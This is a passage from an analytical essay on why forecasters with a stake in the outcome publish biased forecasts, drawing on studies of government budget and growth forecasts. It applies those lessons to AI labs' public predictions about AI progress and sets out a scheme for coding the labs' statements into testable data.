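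They also looked at a second, much smaller survey that lists each forecaster's employer. Estimates for academics were closer to 0.5 than those for people in industry and banking. At the 10% level, they rejected the joint hypothesis of rationality and symmetric costs for none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six of the 15 bankers. This is roughly what one would expect if employers' costs shape forecasts, though 33 people are too few to confirm it.

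Asymmetric losses can also hide errors in a lab's private expectations. A lab that privately expected too much progress, but lowered its public forecasts out of caution, could have an average error of zero. Elliott and colleagues calculate that, with sufficiently asymmetric losses, the ordinary test would almost never detect an inefficiency as large as 3.5 standard errors.

### Government forecasters

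The US government offers a natural comparison, because two agencies that answer to different branches forecast the same economy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) prepares the president's budget, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress. Krol (2014), in *Forecast Bias of Government Agencies*, estimated an asymmetric loss function for each agency and for the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts.

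OMB over-forecast real growth by 5% at a two-year horizon and by 14% at five years, while CBO and the Blue Chip consensus forecast too low at both horizons. Making the usual assumption that over- and under-forecasts are equally bad for the forecaster, earlier studies had mostly found that the two agencies failed to make full use of available information. Krol no longer found this once he allowed one kind of error to be worse than the other.

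His explanation is that an optimistic growth forecast raises projected revenue, which lets an administration avoid unpopular spending cuts or tax increases. A former CBO director who had also worked in the White House describes the difference similarly in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget*, saying that for people on the president's side, "your only objective is implementing the president's agenda". The 2026 forecasts show a gap in the same direction. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* gives OMB's growth forecast as 3.2%, against 2.2% from CBO and 2.3% from the Federal Reserve.

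There are reasons to be cautious about the political explanation. CBO leaned the same way as private forecasters, who don't serve Congress, so its low forecasts may reflect unexpectedly strong growth in the period more than a preference for erring low. CBO's 2013 review of its record found that its forecasts, the administration's and the Blue Chip consensus had generally had similar average errors, which is hard to reconcile with CBO and the administration having opposite asymmetries in their loss functions. *The Prudence Bias* (de Sousa, 2021), a master's thesis using the same family of loss functions, found that the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank, like the administration, leaned towards over-forecasting growth, although neither has a budget to defend.

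Forecasts by European governments give a similar result. *Are GDP forecasts optimal?* (Giovannelli and Pericoli, 2020) tested growth forecasts for European countries from 1999 to 2017. Governments' forecasts were biased and failed the test of rationality under symmetric squared loss, but passed under more general assumptions. One of the tests they passed, developed by Patton and Timmermann, doesn't require the analyst to specify the shape of the loss function.

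Both the optimistic bias and the estimated asymmetry, α, grew between one-year and two-year forecasts. A fixed α would already produce more bias at two years, because the more distant future is more uncertain. A rising α means that governments weigh optimistic and pessimistic errors differently at longer horizons. Perhaps they do, since a flattering forecast for the year after next supports this year's budget and few voters will check it. But the higher α could also reflect over-optimism about the more distant future, in which case Giovannelli and Pericoli's test would classify a mistake as a preference.

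### Standing out and fitting in

So far, the harm a forecaster suffers from an error has depended only on the error's size and direction. Competition with other forecasters also gives them reasons to publish something other than their best estimate, even when over- and under-forecasting are equally bad.

*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all share the same information and beliefs. Some of their customers follow forecasts closely and reward accuracy over time. Occasional customers go to whoever did best last time.

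A toy example shows how the second kind of customer affects forecasts. Suppose 100 forecasters all put an 80% chance on some milestone arriving after 2030 and 20% on it arriving earlier, and those who guess right share a prize. If everyone says "after", each can expect 0.8% of the prize, while a lone dissenter would have a 20% chance of taking all of it. Forecasters therefore keep switching until 80 say "after" and 20 say "before", when each can expect 1%. Twenty people are then publishing a forecast they think is probably wrong, but the crowd as a whole is informative because the spread of published forecasts matches the shared beliefs. A company that was always among the 20 would have a long record of forecasts that were too early.

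In the full model, forecasters whose pay depends most on publicity stray furthest from the consensus. Laster and colleagues found support for this in twenty years of Blue Chip growth forecasts. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many regularly departed widely from it, and the size of the departures varied with the forecaster's industry. Mitchell and Pearce found a similar pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel of economists, where independent forecasters seemed to make more radical predictions than those at financial institutions.

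Concern for reputation can bias forecasts in the opposite direction. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model forecasters who each have private evidence as well as a view they all share. Suppose the shared view is that a benchmark score will reach 60, one forecaster's private evidence points to 80, and the two are equally reliable. Her honest forecast is 70.

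If she wants an audience to think she has good private evidence, she does better to forecast something other than what she expects. The audience will infer her evidence from her forecast and judge her by how close that evidence was to the outcome. She expects the outcome to be near 70, so she wants the audience to think her evidence pointed to 70. An honest forecaster with that evidence would have forecast 65, so she forecasts 65.

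In a contest that only the closest forecaster wins, she goes past 70 instead. Moving a little away from her best estimate barely reduces her chance of being right, but there are fewer rivals further from 60 to share the prize with. Ottaviani and Sørensen derive the weight she should put on her private evidence as

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

where τ is the precision of her evidence and ν the precision of the shared view. With equal precisions, C is 0.62.

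| Her aim | Weight on private evidence | Published forecast | Slope of outcomes on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 70 | 1 |
| Looking well informed to a trusting audience | 0.25 | 65 | 2 |
| Winning a contest | 0.62 | 72.4 | 0.81 |

The last column gives the slope b from the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, which in principle lets an analyst tell shading from exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite studies whose errors fit the contest pattern. However, overconfidence or careless coding of the forecasts would also produce a slope below 1.

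The shading works only while the audience takes her forecast at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that once listeners see through it, forecasts become vague rather than shaded. She might say only "high" or "low", which is unbiased but conveys less than she knows. AI executives who say "within a few years" could be doing this, or they could just be unsure. The result also changes if she already knows how good she is. Better-informed people hold views further from the consensus, so a forecaster confident of her own talent has a reason to exaggerate to show it. A lab that thinks it can predict AI progress better than outsiders is in roughly that position.

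### Which way would an AI lab lean?

Reputation and contests push forecasts towards the crowd or away from it, without favouring fast progress over slow. A consistent lean in one direction requires something more, such as a stake in what listeners do. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave such a stake out of their basic model and assume that forecasters can't affect the outcome. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later brought reputation, contests and bias into one framework. A model of AI labs' forecasts would need all of these elements, because the labs build and sell the technology they forecast.

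AI labs can benefit commercially from forecasting fast progress. Investors will pay more for a company whose revenue they expect to arrive sooner, and a talented researcher may prefer an employer who says the important work will happen in the next two years. Labs get these benefits immediately, even though an error in a five-year forecast takes five years to show. A forecast of fast progress also attracts more attention if the consensus is slow, because it stands out.

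An early date may also be a management tool. An executive who would accept December might announce October, knowing the team has perhaps a 30% chance of making it, because people work harder when a deadline is near. OpenAI's goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 was partly a forecast and partly an instruction to its own staff. If such a target speeds up the work, it changes the outcome being forecast, so the error depends on how much the target sped up the work as well as how well the company predicted.

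Fast forecasts can also come from public-spirited motives. Suppose a lab's beliefs about when AGI will arrive have a median of 2032 and a 25th percentile of 2029. It thinks each year of warning society too late does three times as much damage as each year of warning too early. By the same calculation as before, it should publish 2029. (Warning too late means over-forecasting the date, so α is 0.25 and the lab picks a low percentile instead of a high one.) The lab would see a 75% chance of that date passing without AGI, and would accept that, at least until repeated misses led people to ignore its forecasts.

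A government that reads 2029 as the lab's median and then adds its own safety margin will count the caution twice. An investor estimating when revenue will arrive may not need the margin. The lab could avoid both problems by stating that it sees a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2032.

Fear of regulation or liability gives labs a reason to forecast slow progress. A company that predicts its next model will help people build weapons invites lawmakers to restrict it, and if the harm occurs, the prediction could be evidence that the company foresaw it. Predictions of mass unemployment carry similar political risks. The same lab could therefore predict useful capabilities too early and dangerous ones too late, and an analyst who pooled the two kinds of forecast might find no bias.

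All of this is inference from the labs' interests. It gives reasons to look for bias in either direction, but little basis for estimating how large that bias would be.

### Three labs with the same errors

Three hypothetical labs each forecast benchmark scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and all three publish a forecast of 76.7.

- Alder believes the mean is 76.7 and says so. It is mistaken.
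- Birch knows the mean is 70, but it thinks under-forecasting is three times as costly and publishes its 75th percentile.
- Cedar also knows the mean is 70, and publishes 76.7 because it is raising money.

The three forecasters make identical errors, so no test that uses only forecasts and outcomes can distinguish mistaken belief, asymmetric caution and salesmanship. If loss is assumed to grow linearly with the size of the error, the estimate of α tends towards 0.75 for all three, although that value describes only Birch's preferences. Passing the J-test doesn't help much, because it shows only that some loss function could have made the forecasts rational.

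A motive can seem to explain a forecasting pattern that has another cause. Stock analysts often start with high profit forecasts and lower them as the reporting date approaches, and a common explanation is that they want to please the managers of the firms they cover. But *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias* documents a similar downward drift in the growth forecasts of professional forecasters affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have strong incentives to be unbiased.

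Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert linked economists in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey to their political affiliations, in work excerpted by Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025). Under Republican presidents, Republican-affiliated forecasters projected growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic-affiliated ones did, and their forecasts were less accurate. Some may have been trying to please clients, but sincere belief seems at least as likely, because inaccurate forecasts could damage their professional reputations.

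Internal plans could expose Cedar, and Birch might explain its safety margin if asked. Analysts can also check whether forecasts shift when the incentive changes, as *Electoral Cycles in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Cipullo and Reslow, 2022) does for governments' growth forecasts around elections.

For now, a planner who only wants to correct the forecast can subtract 6.7 points in all three cases, but this correction will become inaccurate at a different time in each. Cedar's bias may vanish once it has raised its money, Birch's will shrink as the outcome becomes more certain, and Alder's will last until Alder learns from its mistakes.

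## How biased are official forecasters with a stake in the outcome?

Governments, like AI labs, have a stake in their own forecasts, since an optimistic budget forecast can delay unpopular spending cuts and tax rises. Unlike the labs, governments have forecast the same things every year for decades, and statistical offices publish the outcomes, so economists can measure how biased forecasters with this kind of stake are.

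*Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) compares official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. Frankel subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so a positive figure in this section means the forecast was too high. This is the forecast error with its sign reversed. The budget balance is revenue minus spending, so when a government forecasts it too high, the deficit turns out bigger (or the surplus smaller) than forecast.

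| Years ahead | Budget balance too high by (% of GDP) | Growth too high by (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

US and British government forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too high by about 3% of GDP, roughly the size of those countries' average deficits. In effect, both governments kept forecasting that the deficit would be gone in three years.

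Much of the error in budget forecasts comes from errors in growth forecasts. Frankel estimates that when growth falls one percentage point short of forecast, the budget balance falls short by about half a percent of GDP. On that estimate, over-forecasting growth accounts for nearly all of the average budget bias in one-year forecasts and about 60% of it in three-year forecasts. Some of the rest may come from ministries spending more than planned.

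Frankel thinks the bias grows with the horizon because greater uncertainty leaves more room for wishful thinking. That is plausible, but a forecaster with a fixed preference for erring high would show the same pattern. The sample also changes with the horizon, from 399 budget forecasts at one year to 179 at three, of which 164 are European. Many of the European records begin around 1999, so a good share of the three-year forecasts extended into the 2008 financial crisis.

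The forecasts were worst in booms. For every 1% that output stood above its trend, the growth forecast was too high by a further 0.2 points one year ahead, 0.5 two years ahead and 0.7 three years ahead. Officials seem to have expected booms to last. They also forecast badly in slumps, expecting recovery sooner than it came. One problem with this evidence is that economists usually estimate the trend with hindsight, which makes output before a crash look further above trend than it did at the time. In later work, Frankel and his co-author Jesse Schreger concede this about a similar measure, but they report that the results generally hold when they use recent growth instead.

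### Forecasts that stop at 3%

The European Union's Stability and Growth Pact forbids deficits above 3% of GDP. Only euro members face sanctions for breaking the limit, and in practice the penalty has been political embarrassment. Instead of cutting its deficit, a government near the limit can forecast that the deficit will shrink.

Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that before the financial crisis, euro governments only once forecast that they would breach the 3% of GDP deficit limit two years ahead. The distribution of actual deficits showed no break at 3%. In the extreme case, Greece's government forecast in 2000 that its deficit would be below 2% of GDP in one year and below 1% in two, with a surplus in three. The actual deficit was between 4% and 5%, and the government kept publishing similar forecasts for another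 decade.

Other European governments, like Greece's, expected their deficits to shrink quickly. Across 17 European countries, for each extra 1% of GDP of deficit, governments forecast an extra improvement of 0.29% of GDP the next year, but the actual extra improvement was 0.09%. Over three years, they forecast an extra improvement of 0.58% of GDP, and the actual figure was 0.13%.

Euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit overestimated their future budget balances by more than other European governments with equally large deficits. The extra bias was 1.8% of GDP in one-year forecasts and 2.2% in two-year forecasts. It is less clear that crossing the limit caused this difference. When Frankel and Schreger also let the effect of the deficit's size differ between euro members and other countries, the extra bias from crossing the limit fell to 0.2% of GDP in one-year forecasts and was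 no longer statistically significant. Deficits over the limit are also large, and 17 countries are too few to separate the two effects well.

Frankel's earlier study offers a small piece of evidence about motive. In the five years before countries joined the euro, their growth forecasts were too high but their budget forecasts were not. To join, a country had to show a low actual deficit, so forecasting one would not have helped. Budget forecasts became too optimistic only once a good forecast could itself keep a government out of trouble.

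### The gap test

All of these results compare forecasts with outcomes, so governments' errors after 2007 could reflect bad luck rather than bias, because nearly everyone failed to predict the worst recession in decades. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (Frankel and Schreger, 2016) addresses this by comparing government forecasts with private forecasts of the same outcomes.

They took each government's forecast from its annual budget and matched it with the average of the private forecasts that the firm Consensus Economics collects every month. The two forecasts had to be for the same country and year, and their dates could be no more than two months apart. Frankel and Schreger then calculated two numbers:

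gap = official forecast − private forecast

overshoot = official forecast − outcome

Anyone can calculate the gap on the day the budget comes out, but can calculate the overshoot only once the outcome is known. The averages of both over all countries and years are below, with standard errors in brackets.

| Forecast | Average gap | Official overshoot | Private overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 year | 0.16 (0.03) | 0.47 (0.49) | 0.30 (0.48) |
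| Growth, 2 years | 0.14 (0.05) | 1.24 (0.74) | 1.11 (0.74) |
| Budget, 1 year | 0.26 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.34) | 0.08 (0.34) |
| Budget, 2 years | 0.48 (0.09) | 1.06 (0.54) | 0.58 (0.55) |

The growth figures cover 26 countries at one year and 23 at two, and the budget figures cover 12 and 10. None of the official overshoots differs from zero at the 5% level, but all four gaps between the official and private overshoots do. At one year, the growth gap is only a third as large as the official overshoot, but it is about six times its standard error. The gaps are much less noisy because a surprise recession raises both overshoots together, and the effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

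The table also shows how much of the over-optimism is specific to governments. Official forecasts of growth two years ahead overshot by 1.24 points. Private forecasters, who have much less reason to flatter the government, overshot by 1.10 points, so the gap between the two accounts for 11% of the official overshoot. For budgets, the gap accounts for 77% of the official overshoot one year ahead and 45% two years ahead. Comparing official growth forecasts only with outcomes, and attributing the whole error to politics, would therefore overstate the effect of the government's stake.

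The second half of the test asks whether the gap predicts the overshoot:

overshoot = c + γ × gap + noise

If γ is 0, disagreement with private forecasters reveals nothing about the official error. If γ is 1, a government that goes one point above the private forecast ends up, on average, a full point further above the outcome. Rearranging the equation shows how much weight each forecast deserves:

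expected outcome = (1 − γ) × official forecast + γ × private forecast − c

Frankel and Schreger prefer a version that gives each year its own constant, so that a worldwide recession can't drive the result. It tests whether the government forecasts that were furthest above private forecasts in a given year were also furthest above the outcomes.

| Forecast | γ | Standard error | γ without 2008 and 2009 |
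|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 1 year | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Growth, 2 years | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Budget, 1 year | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Budget, 2 years | 1.21 | 0.58 | 1.13 |

Suppose a government forecasts growth of 3% for next year and private forecasters say 2%. With γ at 0.68, about two-thirds of the gap is excess, so a reader should expect growth of about 2.3% before allowing for that year's common surprise. The government could have read the private forecasts, so it failed the test of efficiency by ignoring them. The two results for growth are significant at the 5% level. For budgets, the two-year result is significant only at the 10% level, and the one-year result is not significant.

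The yearly constants are hard to use in practice because nobody knows a year's common surprise until the year is over. Without them, γ for growth is 1.11 at one year, so the gap is still a useful warning, but γ falls to 0.00 at two years. Even at one year, the gap alone explains only 7% of the variation in official errors.

Frankel and Schreger think the gap is more useful for identifying which governments are over-optimistic than when they are. Greece forecast faster growth than private forecasters did in 11 of 12 years, and had the most biased growth forecasts at both horizons. But their figures suggest the gap also helps identify when governments are over-optimistic, because γ for one-year growth hardly changes when they add a constant for each country, which removes any permanent optimism.

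Unlike the official forecasts, private forecasts show no break at the 3% limit, and they usually predicted correctly which countries would breach it. Frankel and Schreger conclude that governments were gaming the rule, because a government that was merely hopeful would have no reason to stop at exactly 3%. However, the comparison is narrow because Consensus Economics had no budget forecasts for Greece, Spain, Portugal and several other members, so the private forecasts for euro members in those years are almost all for France, Germany and Italy.

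### How much the results move

An earlier draft, Frankel and Schreger's *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* (2014), used more countries and calculated standard errors more simply. Its average growth gaps, 0.14 and 0.16 points, are close to the final ones. Its budget gaps are much smaller, at 0.09% of GDP instead of 0.26% one year ahead, and 0.17% instead of 0.48% two years ahead. The later version dropped countries whose fiscal year differs from the calendar year, including the US, Britain and Canada, from the budget comparison. The growth gap is therefore more reliable than the exact size of the budget gap.

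The standard errors changed even more. In the draft, the two-year official growth forecasts were too high by 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.21, which appears highly significant. In the final version, the bias was 1.24 points with a standard error of 0.74, which is not significant even at the 10% level. The final method allows for overlapping forecasts and for recessions that hit many countries at once, so the nearly 300 forecasts count as far fewer independent observations.

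A government's forecasts can look biased in different directions depending on the period studied. Frankel cites work by Alan Auerbach finding that the White House budget office overestimated revenue from 1986 to 1993 and underestimated it from 1993 to 1999. Canada's government underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s, then overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it didn't want to miss the balanced-budget target it had adopted. Canadian ministers had a stake in their forecasts throughout, but caution served them better once missing a target became the bigger embarrassment.

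Several official forecasters show little bias or lean towards caution. Frankel found that South Africa, Canada and New Zealand forecast worse budgets on average than they got. Frankel and Schreger cite a study of Dutch budget plans from 1958 to 2009 that found no bias on average. In the US, *On the performance of US fiscal forecasts* (2020) reports that the Congressional Budget Office's fiscal forecast errors between 1984 and 2016 averaged relatively close to zero, especially for spending.

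### Japan, Germany and the IMF

Japan's government has long had a reputation for over-optimism. *Forecast accuracy of the Japanese government* (Ashiya, 2007) studied its forecasts for 1981 to 2001 and calls the year-ahead forecast "too optimistic" in its subtitle. Frankel puts the bias at 0.7 percentage points at a horizon of 16 months and reports that private forecasts were significantly more accurate. The government did better at short range. *Twenty-two Years of the Japanese Institutional Forecasts* (Ashiya, 2005) tested 38 private institutions and found that about half of their forecasts for the current year were inferior to the government's or to those of standard statistical models. This fits the idea that wishful thinking needs some uncertainty, since much of a year's data is available by the middle of that year.

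That reputation later became partly outdated. In 1998 a new head of Japan's Economic Planning Agency promised official forecasts that would come true. Iizuka (2014), in *政府の経済見通しは、相変わらず「使えない」のか?* (roughly, "Is the government's economic outlook still useless?"), cites a comparison with 16 leading private institutes in which the government ranked last in the 1990s and third in the 2000s. But according to the Japan Economic Foundation, the official outlook again became more optimistic than private ones in fiscal 2013, when the government launched its Abenomics growth programme.

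The gap was still there in December 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Raises FY 2026 Economic Growth Forecast to 1.3 Pct* reports an average private forecast of 0.8% and says the government would use its own, higher figure to estimate tax revenue. Applying Frankel and Schreger's γ of 0.68 would lower the official forecast by about a third of a percentage point. However, their sample did not include Japan, and the fiscal year doesn't end until March 2027.

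A longer Japanese government forecast can be compared with forecasts by people who had no obvious stake. Morikawa surveyed 608 economists, most of them academics, in 2006 and 2007 and asked them to forecast average growth over the next ten years. Excluding the two crisis years, their forecasts were too high by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points a year. The government had forecast 2.2% a year for roughly the same decade, and actual growth was 1.3%, so its forecast was too high by 0.9 points. Independent economists therefore shared more than half of the government's error. Morikawa suggests that they may have extrapolated from past growth. All 608 forecast one decade in one country, so the survey is close to a single observation of shared bias.

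Germany shows why official forecasts should be compared with private ones. Frankel cites a 2006 study by Jonung and Larch that found notably over-optimistic growth forecasts in Germany and Italy. But in Frankel and Schreger's 2016 data, the German government was only about a tenth of a point more optimistic about growth than private forecasters. Its one-year growth forecasts were too high by 0.34 points, compared with 0.23 for private forecasters, and its two-year forecasts by 0.61, compared with 0.53. Its budget forecasts were slightly too pessimistic. The Italian government's two-year budget forecasts were too high by 1.55% of GDP, compared with 0.67% for private forecasters, which looks much more like the effect of a stake in the outcome.

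International bodies can also face political pressure over their forecasts, and they are not always more accurate than national governments. Iizuka cites a 2013 study by Tsuchiya in which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast Japan's economy more accurately than the Japanese government did. But Frankel and Schreger point out that governments can press the IMF before it publishes a forecast for their country, and they are unsure whether to class it with official or private forecasters. They also cite work showing that the European Commission's budget forecasts were no better than those of the national governments it supervises and were influenced by similar political factors.

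### What independence achieves

Chile is Frankel's model of reform. Since 2000 its government has had to set its budget using estimates from two expert panels, one on how far output is from its trend and the other on the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Frankel credits this system with keeping official forecasts free of over-optimism. The one-year-ahead forecasts were too low on average, by 0.8 percentage points for growth and 1.4% of GDP for the budget balance.

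However, those averages cover 1977 to 2009, and more than two-thirds of that period came before the reform, so Chile may already have been cautious. In Frankel and Schreger's later 14-year sample, Chile's growth forecasts were too high by 0.35 points, although its budget forecasts were still too low. The panels may have helped, but the Chilean record is weaker evidence of that than Frankel suggests.

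Frankel and Schreger's 2013 study compared European countries with and without an independent body that published its own budget forecasts. Among euro governments already over the 3% deficit limit, those with such a body had a forecast bias that was smaller by 2.7% of GDP one year ahead and 2.8% two years ahead. No EU government was legally required to use the independent forecast, so if the effect is real, it comes from having a credible competing forecast in public.

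Frankel and Schreger doubt that they can interpret this as cause and effect, since a country that cares about honest forecasts is more likely both to create an independent body and to forecast honestly. The sample has only 15 countries. Outside the euro area, they estimate that official forecasts are somewhat more optimistic where there is an independent body. The case for independence therefore rests partly on common sense and partly on the finding that private forecasters were less biased than governments.

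Independent forecasters can also receive misleading instructions. Frankel notes that American politicians have passed temporary tax cuts that they openly intended to extend, because the Congressional Budget Office then had to forecast a limited loss of revenue. Independence doesn't help forecasters predict an event that nobody expects, as the private forecasters' record in 2008 shows.

A more modest safeguard is for forecasters to publish their own errors. The Tokyo Foundation complains that Japan's government rarely reviews the accuracy of its estimates, while Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes charts comparing its estimates with later data. Forecasters who have to publish last year's error next to this year's forecast will at least find it harder to repeat a decade of errors like Greece's.

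### From finance ministries to AI labs

Official forecasts suggest where to look for bias in lab forecasts. Government forecasts were most biased at long horizons, where governments would not be held to account for years, and around a threshold that carried a penalty. An analyst of AI labs might look at forecasts that fall just in time for a funding round, or just short of a capability that would bring in regulators. Canada's budget forecasts switched from optimistic to pessimistic, so the bias can go in either direction.

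Lab forecasts can also be compared with those of independent forecasters, as official forecasts are. If both groups expect too much progress, or too little, most of the labs' error may come from how hard AI is to predict. The labs' stake could explain only the difference between the two groups' forecasts. But that difference is more likely to reflect real knowledge than a gap between a finance ministry and a bank, because a lab may know about models it hasn't released, while a ministry and a bank mostly read the same statistics.

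The sizes of these biases can't be applied to AI labs, since a bias of 1.1 percentage points in two-year growth forecasts can't be converted into a number of months to add to a lab's date for AGI. Frankel could pool hundreds of forecasts because governments forecast the same quantities every year and statistical offices measure them. Labs change what they forecast from year to year, and sometimes announce themselves that a prediction has come true. Even with that much data, Frankel and Schreger could not show that official growth forecasts were biased by comparing them with outcomes alone, and a lab's record is far shorter.

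Labs also partly control what they forecast. Governments partly control their budgets but have much less control over growth, so budget forecasts are the closer parallel. Frankel notes that budget plans can also serve as ambitious targets. OpenAI's date for a research intern was likewise both a forecast and a target. Greece's government could have met its forecasts by cutting spending, and they failed partly because it didn't. Similarly, a lab may predict the technology correctly but miss its own release date because it moved its engineers to other work, or it may meet the date by releasing a weaker model. It has less control over the whole industry's progress or AI's effect on jobs, so errors in those forecasts are better evidence of its judgment.

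## What have AI labs predicted, and how can it be turned into data?

AI labs' forecasts are scattered across interviews, policy papers, staff targets and legal filings, often as half a sentence, whereas finance ministries publish theirs in tables that economists can test. Someone has to turn the labs' statements into rows of data before testing them, and the choices made in doing so can decide the result.

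### Where the forecasts come from

The boldest forecasts come from interviews. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He also expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in "another two years, three years, maybe four years", and put his confidence at 70 or 80 percent. Few lab forecasts include a probability, so this one is valuable, even though it isn't clear which of the three dates the probability applies to. Altman's forecast that AGI will "probably get developed during this president's term", which jessicata includes in the 2025 compilation, is more typical. It has a usable deadline, January 2029, but no numerical probability and no definition of AGI.

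Company documents are more considered, but they can express the same expectation with different degrees of confidence. In its March 2025 response to a White House request for ideas on AI policy, Anthropic defined "powerful AI" as AI that can match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any digital interface a human worker uses, work alone for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. In a summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but in the introduction it wrote without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration".

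If powerful AI arrived in mid-2028, the website's forecast would be more than a year too early, while the introduction and Amodei's two to four years would both be right. The statement that uses "could" would be neither right nor wrong. All four statements date from the same month, and an analyst who was free to pick one could get almost any result.

OpenAI's best-known document of this kind is hard to test for a different reason. In a passage that jessicata quotes, the company wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." It was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in "2028 and beyond". There is no agreed measure of a "very small" discovery, and "2028 and beyond" sets no deadline after which the second forecast could be judged wrong.

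Some labs also publish dated internal goals. OpenAI aims to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to AI Prophecy Index (2025), a website that tracks AI predictions, Altman specified that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. If coders count that as part of the goal, the goal becomes harder to meet. AI Prophecy Index also writes that Altman "publicly committed" to the dates, which makes them sound more like promises than goals. Coders should therefore work from the speaker's own words rather than from summaries.

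Technical predictions start from a measured trend, most famously scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues measured these trends when models cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, and forecast that they would continue for models costing up to $10 billion.

Other technical predictions extend a trend over time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the length of software task that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could complete at 12 hours, up from an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year earlier, with the length doubling roughly every four months. If that continued, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and tasks that take weeks could follow in 2027. Anthropic gave no figures for those dates, but the trend implies them.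 Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, nine months of growth gives

12 × 2^(9/4) ≈ 57 hours

by December 2026, and a further year gives about 460 hours. An analyst can test these numbers, as long as the dataset shows that they are the analyst's and that Anthropic made them conditional on the trend.

The 2025 submission also contains a much clearer technical forecast, which has attracted less attention. Anthropic projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. The forecast has a unit and a date, and is explicitly worded as a projection ("we project"). It also supported Anthropic's request for a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI, so it is a good candidate for a test of bias.

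Safety policies sometimes supply what interviews lack, a rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. Anthropic's policy sorts models into levels of danger, and a model reaches level 3 if, for example, it would let an unskilled person do work with biological weapons that now takes a PhD in virology. In March 2025 Amodei said of level 3, "We may actually hit that this year." This forecast is fairly specific, but Anthropic itself decides whether its models have reached the level.

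Securities filings are the most cautious source. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, devotes 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning describes what the technology "could" do, and companies list such risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so it isn't a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, which is closer to a goal.

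The dataset should include only statements that were public before the outcome. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He may be right, but this should be excluded because he was recalling a forecast.

### Turning a sentence into a row

A workable scheme needs seven fields, plus the forecast's exact words and a link to the source. The right-hand column shows the entries for Amodei's remark that AI would write 90% of code.

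| Field | What the coder records | Entry for the 90% remark |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Name, role and company | Dario Amodei, chief executive, Anthropic |
| Date | When the speaker said it | March 2025 |
| Event | What has to happen | AI "is writing 90 percent of the code" |
| Deadline | The last date that counts | September 2025 |
| Probability | A number if there is one, otherwise the words | No number; "I think" |
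| Resolution rule | What evidence settles it, and who decides | None given |
| Type | Forecast, goal or possibility | Forecast |

Missing values cause most of the trouble in coding these forecasts. Amodei gave a range of three to six months and no probability. Redwood Research took his median to be about four and a half months, which would put the chance of success within six months at around 65%. That is a sensible guess, but a coder should mark it as one so that later readers don't think Amodei gave the figure himself.

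If the speaker gave no resolution rule, the coder has to write one, preferably before looking at the outcome. In doing so, the coder can easily change the predicted event by accident. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that within five years deep learning would "do better than radiologists", and that hospitals should stop training them. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) graded this by whether AI had displaced radiologists, and marked it as missed because their number had grown. The number of radiologists is a fair test of his advice about training, but it doesn't measure how well software reads scans, which is what he forecast.

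AI Prophecy Index made the opposite kind of change to a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It counted the prediction as confirmed by adding up the total cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, much of which has nothing to do with AI.

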